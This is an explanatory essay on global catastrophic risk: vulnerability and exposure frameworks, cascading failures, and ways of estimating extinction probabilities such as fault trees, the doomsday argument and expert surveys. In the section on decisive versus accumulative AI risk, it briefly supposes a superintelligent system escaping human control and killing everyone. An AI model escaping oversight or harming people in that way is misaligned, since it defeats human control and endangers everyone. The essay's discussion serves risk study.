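In Tonn and MacGregor's scenario, humanity dies out through a series of disasters, each of which leaves the survivors less able to cope with the next. The etiological approach, which starts from a single cause, can miss how much such weakness matters. If a storm closes a port for a month, people on an island that imports its food may go hungry, while those on an island that grows its own may hardly notice.

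According to *Extinction of the human species*, many hazards could cause a global catastrophe but are unlikely to kill everyone on their own. They could, however, set off or coincide with other disasters. Past mass extinctions partly support this concern. At the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, the climate warmed, the oceans became more acidic and lost oxygen, and methane escaped. Volcanic eruptions in India may partly explain why ecosystems were already weak when the asteroid struck at the end of the Cretaceous. These cases suggest that stresses can reinforce one another, but some of the interactions took thousands of years, and the species that died out, unlike humans, could not store grain or plan ahead.

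### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in the 2018 special issue of *Futures*, argue that civilisation could also end through slow and unspectacular failures. They accept that a large enough hazard could destroy humanity directly. Their point is that a catastrophe doesn't need such a hazard. They borrow a formula from disaster studies:

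Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

Hazard, vulnerability or exposure can be the decisive factor. For a few hazards, the other two factors hardly matter. If a physics experiment changed the laws of nature in our part of the universe, no building code or food reserve would help. Vulnerability would be decisive if the whole world lived on one variety of wheat, because an ordinary crop disease could cause a famine. Exposure would be decisive if every power grid were connected to every other, since a local fault could reach everyone. Something still has to start the process, but it can be too small for anyone to notice. Liu and colleagues quote the historian Niall Ferguson, who compares civilisations to a sandcastle that a single extra grain can bring down.

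The terms have no units, so nobody can calculate a probability from the formula. Because the three factors are multiplied, there is no risk unless all of them are present. Multiplying them also suggests that halving vulnerability would lower the risk as much as halving the hazard, so a government may still be able to reduce the risk from a danger it cannot prevent.

Liu and colleagues classify vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. Three of the four classes of vulnerability follow the legal ideas of omission, negligence and intention.

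| Origin | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Existing at all | Humans need a constant supply of food, water and air | Asteroids can hit the planet people live on |
| Omission, or an indirect link | No country has deployed a defence against asteroids | Fleets catch fish faster than stocks recover |
| Negligence, or a direct link | Most computers use chips with the same security flaws | People clear forests for farms and cities |
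| Intention | A nuclear state keeps missiles ready to launch on warning | States keep biological weapons as a deterrent |

Law can do little about the first class and more about the others, but people may have reasons to keep a weakness. A false alarm could start a nuclear war if a country launches its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack. Liu and colleagues cite the theorist Kenneth Boulding, who argued that deterrence requires some danger of this kind, because weapons that could never go off would not deter anyone. After Hurricane Katrina, the United States government spent billions of dollars rebuilding New Orleans, although the city remains unsafe even with better flood defences. People stay in dangerous places for their culture, history or work, so reducing exposure can mean asking them to give up things they value more than safety.

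The classes are not always easy to apply. Liu and colleagues describe asteroids as an exposure that present technology cannot overcome, but elsewhere they say the technology for a defence exists and nobody has deployed it. They also list global travel networks under vulnerability but other worldwide networks, such as the internet, under exposure. Two careful people could classify the same weakness differently, though a classification can still be useful if it leads researchers to notice a weakness they had overlooked.

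Liu and colleagues also worry that solutions that are too simple provide what they call symbolic safety. A government that pays for more vaccine factories has done something useful, but it may then consider the problem of pandemics solved and ignore the distrust that makes people refuse vaccines.

### A large asteroid and a moderate eruption

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, from the same special issue, Avin, Wintle and colleagues divide a catastrophe differently, by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond some limit would significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems include the physical conditions for life, the body's cells and organs, ecosystems, health care and the food supply. Harm can spread through air and water,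 through things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms, or through human networks, such as airlines and the internet.

The main example is a large asteroid impact. The blast would kill people in one region, and the impact would throw up dust that would spread through the atmosphere and block sunlight around the world. Crops would fail, and if the darkness lasted long enough, most of the deaths could come from hunger. In this scheme, the food supply is the critical system, dust in the atmosphere is the means of spread, and the lack of any way to deflect the asteroid is a failure of prevention.

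In Liu and colleagues' formula, the asteroid is the hazard, and almost everyone is exposed because almost all food depends on sunlight. Vulnerability depends on how much food people have stored and whether they can produce more in the dark. Exposure would vary by region. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, climate models indicate that the effects of sunlight-blocking disasters could differ greatly, and some of that work suggests that island nations in the Southern Hemisphere would suffer less than countries on the northern continents after a nuclear war.

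An asteroid's size matters a great deal, because a small one would not raise enough dust to darken the planet. Volcanologists have often thought about eruptions in the same way. They measure eruptions on the Volcanic Explosivity Index (VEI), where each step above 2 means roughly ten times as much erupted material. *No Place to Hide?* defines a super-eruption as a VEI 8 event, which ejects more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material and could cover a continent in ash. A VEI 5 eruption is roughly a thousand times smaller.

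In *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021), Mani, Tzachor and Cole dispute the assumption that only the largest eruptions could cause a global catastrophe. They point out that critical infrastructure has become concentrated in a few places, some near volcanoes that produce eruptions of 3 to 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index. Sundaram and Mani describe these places as "pinch points", where systems such as shipping lanes and undersea cables converge. An eruption there could interrupt trade and communications far beyond the reach of its ash, while the same eruption on a remote island might do little harm.

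| | Large asteroid | Moderate eruption at a pinch point |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Impact and dust | Ash, landslides or a tsunami |
| Exposure | Nearly everyone who depends on crops | Trade and data that pass through one area |
| Vulnerability | Small food stocks, little food grown without sunlight | Few spare routes and small reserves |
| Critical system | Food supply | Transport and communications, then perhaps food |
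| Means of spread | The atmosphere | Shipping and cable networks |
| Failure of prevention | No deflection of the asteroid | Too much infrastructure in one place |

The mechanism is plausible, but whether it could cause a catastrophe on the scale this field studies is much less certain. When a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, the delay cost billions of dollars in lost trade. Even ten billion dollars would be a thousandth of the ten trillion that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as a clear case of a global catastrophe. A moderate eruption could kill 10% of humanity only through a long series of further failures, in which supplies of food or medicine were interrupted for a long time and companies and governments failed to find other routes. Mani and colleagues still give good reason to include location in assessments of volcanic risk.

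The scheme of Avin and colleagues makes it easier to find protections that work against several hazards. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war have different causes, but each could darken the sky and reduce harvests. A way to produce food without sunlight would help with all three, while deflecting asteroids helps with only one. Avin and colleagues warn that this doesn't automatically make food production the better investment, because the choice also depends on what each measure costs, how well it would work and how probable each disaster is.

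They tabulated eight scenarios by the critical system affected and the way the harm spreads, but left out failures of prevention because these would split each scenario into many more. For example, a pandemic that began because a country spent too little on monitoring animal diseases calls for a different policy from one that began with a laboratory leak. They cited the nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan as an example of an institutional failure, because the authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it.

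### Ecosystems and climate

Environmental damage can cause further damage, whereas dust from an asteroid eventually settles. When warming melts ice, for example, the darker ground or water underneath absorbs more sunlight and warms further. Kareiva and Carranza (2018), in *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, consider this kind of positive feedback the main danger. They name climate change, disruption of the water cycle and ocean acidification as threats to civilisation.

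Feedback is difficult to predict because a small error about its strength can become a large error about the result. Suppose that one degree of warming causes another half a degree, which causes another quarter, and so on. The total approaches two degrees. If each step is 80% as large as the one before, the total approaches five degrees, and at 90% it approaches ten. These numbers are illustrations, not estimates for the real climate. Kareiva and Carranza conclude that scientific ignorance is the greatest source of existential risk from the environment. They are particularly concerned about stresses that interact unexpectedly, because neither technology nor policy can easily prepare for them.

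Ignorance makes it harder to rule out a disaster, but it doesn't show that one is likely. *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, a post on an online forum, argues that people would closely manage the few species they depended on, so losing most others would be more like a farming disaster than the end of humanity. It also argues that only something worse, such as a war or an extreme change in climate, could cause such losses. On this view, ecological collapse could at most be the final contributor to a catastrophe that also had other causes. This is a strong objection to the idea that ecosystem loss could kill everyone directly, but a weaker one to Kareiva and Carranza's concern about how environmental stresses combine. A society that depended on a few carefully managed crops could survive in normal years but have little protection if war interrupted fertiliser supplies or a new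 disease attacked one of the crops.

*Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) cites *Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and colleagues, to support the view that the worst outcomes of climate change would probably come through conflict, famine and mass displacement rather than directly through heat. It also cites that paper for the concern that a changed climate could make it harder to recover from some other catastrophe. Kemp co-wrote both papers, so the newer one is not independent support for the older.

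Sundaram and Mani describe a related danger that other researchers call a "global system death spiral". Climate damage could use up the money and energy that societies need to adapt or to reduce emissions, leaving them more exposed to further damage. A country that spent its whole budget on repairing flooded towns might have nothing left for sea walls. Whether this would happen depends on how quickly the damage grew compared with the country's wealth, so the loop alone is not enough to predict a collapse.

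### Hazard, vulnerability, amplification and latent risk

Arnscheidt and colleagues combine these ideas in a framework with four elements. Hazard has its usual meaning. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how large a catastrophe a given hazard would cause. Amplification is the process by which damage grows far beyond the hazard's direct effects. Latent risk is danger that present conditions create but that becomes active only if the world changes.

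A new disease of wheat would be a hazard. The world's reliance on a few staple grains would be a vulnerability, and it would exist even if the disease never appeared. Amplification would occur if governments responded to a failed harvest by banning exports, which would raise prices further and spread the shortage. If farmers had stopped growing older varieties and lost the seeds, that loss would be a latent risk. It would do no harm while the modern varieties did well, but it might leave farmers with nothing to replace the wheat once the disease struck.

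Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate latent risk with a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The particles could reduce warming for as long as the spraying continued. If a war or economic collapse stopped the spraying, the temperature would rise very quickly, an effect known as termination shock. The plan would therefore make a later catastrophe worse even if it worked perfectly until then.

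The framework has no separate category for exposure. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that exposure is easier to separate out in a local disaster, such as an earthquake, because the damage depends on how close people live to it. In a global catastrophe, links between places can turn local exposure into global exposure. Flights can carry a virus from one city to every continent, so an airline network could count as exposure or as vulnerability. Arnscheidt and colleagues count it as vulnerability, which avoids the overlap in Liu and colleagues' classes but makes it harder to distinguish moving people out of danger from helping them withstand it.

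They think vulnerability has been increasing for three reasons. The world is more closely connected, and the number of air passengers rose from two billion to four billion between 2000 and 2019. Many systems have become less diverse. For example, a few crops, companies and countries dominate food production. People also depend more on technology that no single person fully understands. Each change has also brought benefits.

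Arnscheidt and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a hundred ladders leaning against a wall, each with a 5% chance of falling in a storm. If they fall independently, five will fall on average, and the chance that all of them fall is practically zero. If someone ties them together, they support one another, and the chance of a fall might drop to 1%. The average number that fall would then drop from five to one, but there would be a 1% chance that all hundred fall together. Whether to tie them together therefore depends on whether the aim is to reduce average losses or to avoid losing every ladder.

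The ladder comparison makes the argument clear but doesn't show how tightly connected real systems are. Real systems can adapt in ways that ladders can't, such as when ships change course or countries find new suppliers. Arnscheidt and colleagues accept that connections reduce the harm from small shocks. They recommend keeping backups and dividing critical systems into parts that can work separately. They also want societies to keep several ways to respond to a disruption, because nobody can know in advance which will work.

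### One decisive event or many smaller harms

Researchers disagree in a similar way about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive and accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe would be a single overwhelming event, such as a superintelligent system escaping human control and killing everyone. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms would weaken society until it could no longer recover from a shock.

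Liu and colleagues had already argued that a focus on superintelligence leaves out other dangers, such as advanced surveillance. A government could use surveillance to catch someone making a biological weapon, which would reduce one existential risk, but a dictatorship could use the same system to identify and crush its opponents. If the system could also locate a rival's hidden nuclear weapons, the rival might be more tempted to use them before losing them. Unemployment, automated cyberattacks and propaganda might not destroy civilisation, but they could lead to rushed laws and make countries less willing to cooperate against other threats.

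Arnscheidt and colleagues likewise argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe well before anyone builds a system with general human abilities, by destabilising economies and societies or by adding to biological and nuclear dangers. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and distinguishes the first effects of AI from later ones, such as mass unemployment that leads to political instability.

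One objection to the accumulative view is that many small, independent events do not amount to an existential catastrophe. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* describes an approach that takes this position and requires one decisive event, several at the same time, or a connected chain. A fraud in one country and job losses in another would therefore not count merely because both involved AI. A defender of the accumulative view would have to show how the harms reinforce one another. For example, false reports produced by AI might make people distrust official warnings, and that distrust might later make a pandemic harder to control.

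Recovery between shocks is another difficulty for the accumulative view. Suppose a society has 100 units of capacity to deal with emergencies. Each year it loses three to harms from AI and can restore up to four through new laws, better security and retraining, but never beyond the original 100. The harms continue but don't accumulate. If it loses five a year instead, it will be down to 75 after 25 years. No one has a unit for measuring this capacity, so researchers who agree about every individual harm can still disagree about whether the total is rising. Chin complains more generally that writers often describe the risk of extinction from AI vaguely, without giving the steps from current systems to the final harm. An account of a gradual catastrophe needs those steps too.

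Accumulated harms could also make a decisive event more likely. Years of damage to international cooperation, for example, could make it harder to stop a dangerous system when one appeared. Safety tests and controls on the most capable systems would do more to prevent a decisive event than to reduce the slower harms, which might require changes to employment law, computer security and public information.

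### What the approach can predict

None of these frameworks predicts when a catastrophe will happen. Avin and colleagues count how many scenarios affect each system, not how probable those scenarios are, and Arnscheidt and colleagues say their framework is not a complete causal model. They argue that engineers can understand a jet engine from its parts, complicated as it is, but that interactions in the global system produce behaviour nobody could infer from the parts alone. They therefore expect sudden surprises.

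Some researchers hope to detect warning signs before a system changes abruptly. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that these signs have often explained past changes better than they have predicted new ones. It is easier to find a pattern before a known collapse than to tell which of many similar patterns will lead to the next one. Arnscheidt and colleagues therefore recommend flexible institutions and structured ways of collecting expert judgement instead of seeking certainty.

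The approach could also widen the field until almost everything seems to belong in it. Liu and colleagues' examples include greeting customs that spread disease, urbanisation and inequality, and they accept that the event that triggers a collapse might be insignificant. They admit that adding so many factors makes it harder to decide what to do, and that trying to remove one weakness could create another. *What could go wrong?* describes a narrower approach, used in a report by the United Nations disaster-reduction office, of looking for hazards that could escalate into a global catastrophe when they meet particular vulnerabilities and exposures.

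Arnscheidt and colleagues suggest speaking of global catastrophic risk in the singular, with many things contributing to it. Researchers then need to decide only how much soil erosion adds to the total, not whether it is itself an existential risk. Suppose that civilisation has a 1% chance of collapsing this century, and that erosion would raise the chance of never recovering after a collapse from 3% to 6%. Erosion would then add 0.03 percentage points to the risk of permanent collapse. That might justify some spending, but less than a danger that added a whole percentage point. The singular term avoids an argument about labels, but researchers still need such estimates to set priorities.

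Food trade is one of the better sources of numbers, because governments record harvests and grain sales between countries. Suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes of grain, eats 70 million and exports 30 million. If a disaster destroys 20% of the harvest and the country feeds its own people first, it has only 10 million tonnes left to sell, so its exports fall by 67%. A country that normally bought half its grain from this exporter would lose a third of its supply, even if its own harvest was untouched. A 30% harvest loss would end the exports.

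A model can repeat this calculation for every pair of trading countries to show which importers would lose most and which exporters' failure would do the most damage. It can also compare a disaster that reduces every harvest equally with one that mainly affects the large exporters. Researchers can check the model against smaller past shocks, which they cannot do with a formula that has no units. The results still depend on how governments behave. Arnscheidt and colleagues note that when governments respond to high prices by restricting exports, prices usually rise further. A model based on normal trade would then underestimate the shortage. If countries instead shared their stocks or fed less grain to animals, the model might overestimate deaths.

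## How the probability of an unprecedented event is estimated

Researchers can't test an estimate of extinction risk against past human extinctions, the way they can test a model of the food trade against past harvest failures. Many have published estimates anyway. SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox collected more than 60 of them, on 13 kinds of hazard, for a 2020 paper that is now a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). They looked at how each author had reached a number and found no single best method.

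### Records of past events

The simplest method is to calculate an annual probability from the frequency of past events, such as the asteroid impacts that left craters. When no past event is large enough to threaten humanity, analysts can fit a curve to the smaller events and extend it to larger ones, as Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie did for deaths from biological weapons.

The result depends heavily on the slope of the curve. Suppose an attack that kills at least 100 people happens once a year, and attacks become ten times rarer each time the death toll grows tenfold. An attack that killed at least a billion people would then happen about once in ten million years. If attacks became only three times rarer at each step, it would happen about once in 2,200 years. A short record of small attacks may not be enough to determine which slope is right, and it cannot show that the slope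 stays the same for attacks millions of times larger.

Analysts can also break an unprecedented disaster into steps that have happened before, estimate the probability of each step and multiply the results. Martin Hellman used a chain of four events to estimate the probability of a nuclear war that grows out of a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962. In a dispute about experiments that alter influenza viruses, the critics Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby and the influenza researcher Ron Fouchier all multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes and spreads around the world. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that the two sides' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

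Rare events are often missing from a short record. If an asteroid of a certain size has a 0.4% chance of hitting the Earth each year, there is a 67% chance that a century of observations will contain no impact. Gordon Woo, who studies disaster risk, therefore recommends also counting near misses, such as asteroids that pass close to the Earth. A long record can also be misleading if conditions have changed. Laboratories have become safer, so old accident rates overstate the current risk, while air travel, crowded cities and factory farms may mean that old pandemic rates understate it.

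### Models of how systems fail

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards. The analyst asks what could cause it directly, then what could cause each of those causes, and notes whether several causes must occur together or one is enough. The analyst then combines the probabilities of the events at the ends of the branches to calculate the probability of the disaster. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and a colleague used a fault tree to study how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. A fault tree can also help a government find the cheapest place to intervene.

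Fault trees work badly when causes depend on one another. Suppose in an average year there is a 10% chance of a serious false alarm about incoming missiles, and a 2% chance that leaders would believe one. Multiplying the two gives a 0.2% chance that leaders believe a false alarm that year. But alarms and mistaken beliefs are both more likely during a crisis. If the chances are 55% and 11% in one year out of ten, when there is a crisis, and 5% and 1% in the other years, the averages are still 10% and 2%. But the chance that leaders believe a false alarm in a given year is 0.65%, more than three times as high.

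In a Bayesian network, the analyst specifies how the probability of each event depends on the others. This requires many more inputs than a tree, and when evidence is scarce the answer depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. In 2020 Beard, Rowe and Fox knew of no one who had applied the method directly to existential risk. Neither a tree nor a network can include a cause that nobody has thought of.

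Some researchers have adapted large scientific models of the climate, epidemics or asteroid orbits. These models can draw on a great deal of evidence, but most of their builders were not studying catastrophes. An extreme result may be a real warning or a sign that the model has stopped working, and probably only someone who knows the model well can tell which.

### How long humanity has lasted

A few authors have tried to estimate the risk of extinction without evidence about particular hazards. The astrophysicist Richard Gott assumed that we live at no special moment in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we live in its last 2.5%. If humanity is 200,000 years old and this is the last 2.5%, at most 200,000 ÷ 39 years remain, or about 5,100. Gott therefore put the chance that humanity will end within that time at less than 2.5%. Another version of this "doomsday argument" gives a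 20% chance that humanity will not survive the next century. The versions make different assumptions, such as whether to count years or people. New evidence about hazards such as asteroids or weapons does not change their results.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use humanity's age more cautiously, to rule out high rates of natural extinction. They assume that the annual risk has been roughly constant, which fits the fossil record of many other species. If μ (mu) is the annual risk, the chance of lasting t years is:

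P(lasting t years) = e^(−μt)

With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, μt is 200,000 ÷ 87,000, or 2.3, and e^(−2.3) is 0.10, so a species would have about a one in ten chance of lasting as long as *Homo sapiens* has. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance is less than one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the natural risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. The bound of 1 in 870,000 that Rodriguez used comes from the same calculation, using the two million years that the genus *Homo* has existed. The one in ten is the chance of surviving this long if the annual risk is 1 in 87,000, so it doesn't mean there is a 90% chance that the true risk is lower.

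An obvious objection is that only species that have survived can do this calculation. Researchers call this an observer selection effect. If a species always needed 195,000 years to develop science, every species that did the calculation would have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. Only the years it survived after that would be evidence of safety.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that the selection effect is strong only if science cannot develop early. If science can develop by chance at any time and the extinction risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the few species that develop it would typically do so within about 1,000 years, before going extinct, so their histories would be short. Humanity's 200,000-year history is therefore still evidence against such a high risk. In this model, the selection effect weakens the bound only from 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 53,000,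 however slowly science tends to develop.

They argue that development does not follow a fixed timetable, since some people in Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, while such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This supports the reply only indirectly, because art is not science. Other species provide a better check, because humans could be here to study their fossils whether those species lasted a long or a short time. The highest estimate they cite of a typical mammal's extinction risk is equivalent to about 1 in 560,000 a year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen every 17,000 years. Our species would then have lived through about a dozen, which suggests that eruptions of this size seldom threaten everyone.

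The bound applies only to dangers that have stayed the same or become weaker, so it doesn't cover new technology such as nuclear weapons. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take President Kennedy's lower figure for the risk of nuclear war in 1962, one in three, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction. That gives a risk of 1 in 3,000 for that year alone, more than four times their most cautious bound for all natural causes. The one in a thousand is an assumption, but the example shows that a new danger could pose a greater risk than all natural causes even if it had only a small chance of causing extinction.

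Even the risk from natural hazards may have changed. Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, cites a warning from Baum that the estimate ignores how old threats could interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept that travel could make a natural disease more dangerous, but say the bound is still useful. Anyone who puts the annual risk of extinction from natural disease at 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied the risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 under the strictest bound.

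### When a safety argument is wrong

Scientists sometimes reach tiny probabilities from theory instead of records. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. They write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

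The first part of the sum covers the case in which the argument is sound, and the second covers the case in which it is flawed. Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The first part is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total is slightly more than one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

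Ord and colleagues use a study of retractions in medical journals to judge how often arguments fail. The study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the rate of serious error is probably higher, though it may be lower in physics than in medicine.

An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin used an inadequate theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost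 a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Physicists had to make arguments of this kind about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert all the matter in the Earth into more strangelets. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars have survived. One influential analysis calculated how many dangerous strangelets such collisions could have produced without destroying more stars than astronomers observe being destroyed, and put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation.

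Reaching that figure took about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the risk the analysis was meant to measure. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety case that the experts who wrote the original report had missed. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the date at which the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so correcting the gap did not reveal a danger.

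For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, people worried more about microscopic black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous one failed. First, several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and if they were dangerous, charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would already have been trapped inside the Earth and destroyed it. Third, if they somehow lost their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because all three arguments would have to fail for there to be any danger.

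They still thought the report should not be the final word. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, limiting the expected deaths from the experiment to 1,000 would require the probability of disaster to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no basis for being so confident about a probability that hardly anyone knows how to estimate.

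The result depends mainly on how likely disaster would be if the safety argument were wrong. A mistake in the argument removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't create a way for a black hole to swallow the Earth. Someone who would put the chance of that disaster at one in a billion even without the argument will get roughly one in a billion from the formula too. Ord and colleagues use similar reasoning to answer the objection that their method would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that this is safe. There is no plausible way for the pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. The formula therefore casts the most doubt on extremely small probability estimates. No human argument is reliable enough to justify probabilities below 10^−40, which Mangano mentioned at an Oxford conference when discussing a black-hole disaster, according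 to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017).

The LHC has since run for years without a catastrophe. This provides little evidence about the disputed risk, because the Earth would almost certainly have survived even if the risk were one in several million, and nobody would have been left to record its destruction.

### Expert judgement

Of the sources that Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed, 45% relied at least partly on somebody's opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence. An expert considers the evidence and names a probability. This takes little time, and journalists and officials often welcome the result if the expert is well known, but readers usually cannot see how the expert reached it. Some of the figures were by-products of other work. The economist Nicholas Stern, for example, needed one to decide how much weight a review of climate change should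 give to the future.

Tonn and Stiefel suggest that experts state separately how each piece of evidence affects their view. For example, an expert might judge that humans' ability to adapt gives 30% support to the claim that humanity will survive the next thousand years and 10% to the claim that it will not, leaving 60% uncommitted. The expert then combines these judgements by a fixed rule, so that others can see which piece of evidence they disagree about. A few hours of training can also teach most people to judge their own uncertainty more accurately. Beard, Rowe and Fox found that hardly anyone had taken either precaution.

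Taking the median of many experts' estimates cancels out some individual mistakes, provided that the experts do not all make the same ones. Organisers often survey experts at conferences, where participants know one another and may share assumptions. Some organisers give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers, but these questions have to be about other subjects because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

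Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, then read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons before answering again. Their answers may converge because they have learned something or because they want to agree. A newer version called IDEA lets experts discuss their differences directly and doesn't require consensus. Good questions can also help experts who refuse to give an estimate. When David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that killed a billion people, they said it could never happen. He asked what properties such a disease would need, and most then gave usable estimates. One still thought it impossible, but now explained that public health measures would always stop it in time.

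Prediction markets reward people for being right, but no one would be left to collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. The forecasting site Metaculus asks people who bet on human extinction to bet in good faith. One proposal is to have traders buy and sell places in survival shelters, which would be valuable after a catastrophe, though not after extinction.

Beard, Rowe and Fox rated the methods as follows.

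| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness for policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomsday and similar arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Records and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
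| One expert's judgement | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and similar techniques | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

The ratings are themselves informal judgements by three people. Single opinions and simple models may be so common partly because they are rated among the easiest methods to use. Beard, Rowe and Fox would like researchers to use Delphi and related techniques more often, especially for artificial intelligence.

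### One in six, hazard by hazard

The best-known estimate in the field is Toby Ord's personal judgement, in *The Precipice*, that the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about one in six. He gave unaligned artificial intelligence (advanced systems whose goals conflict with human ones) a chance of one in ten and engineered pandemics one in thirty. If the risks are independent, lowering the figure for artificial intelligence alone to one in a hundred would halve the total to one in twelve. Ord says the numbers are meant to show the right order of magnitude. A survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk gave a similar figure, 19% for extinction by 2100, but like Ord's estimate it relied on opinion and attributed most of the risk to new technology.

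Ó hÉigeartaigh's review goes through the hazards one at a time, and the kind of evidence changes along the way.

| Hazard | Main evidence | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid wider than 1 km | Orbits of 95% of these asteroids | 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact in the next century |
| Nearby exploding star or gamma-ray burst | Astronomy | Once every 250 to 500 million years |
| Eruption the size of Toba | Geological record | Once every 60,000 to 6 million years |
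| Nuclear war | Rival climate models | More than 5 billion deaths from a US–Russian war in one model; much milder effects in another |
| Engineered pandemic | Expert judgement | From "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century |
| Artificial intelligence | Expert judgement | 1 in 10 this century (Ord); experts disagree widely |

The first three estimates are for how often an event happens, not how often it kills everyone. The row on nuclear war gives a death toll but no probability. Only the last two rows give estimates for the final outcome, and they have the weakest evidence. The reviewer finds extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely, and thinks technologies that do not yet exist may be the greatest direct danger. He also mistakes Ord's figure for artificial intelligence for the chance of extinction alone, as newspapers have done with Ord's overall estimate of one in six. The philosopher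 David Thorstad has argued that Ord's estimates for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high.

Readers can easily confuse the probability of an event with the probability of its consequences, as two estimates for volcanoes show. Michael Cassidy and Lara Mani wrote in *Nature* in 2022 that there is a one in six chance this century of a magnitude 7 eruption, about the size of Tambora in 1815. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from a supervolcanic eruption in the next hundred years at 1 in 10,000. The first figure is about 1,700 times as high, but it covers eruptions of a size humanity has survived before, while Ord counts only those that end humanity or ruin its future. The two estimates are consistent if no more than about one large eruption in 1,700 has that effect. Cassidy and Mani's figure is also unrelated to Ord's own estimate of one in six, which covers every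 existential risk.

### The 2022 tournament

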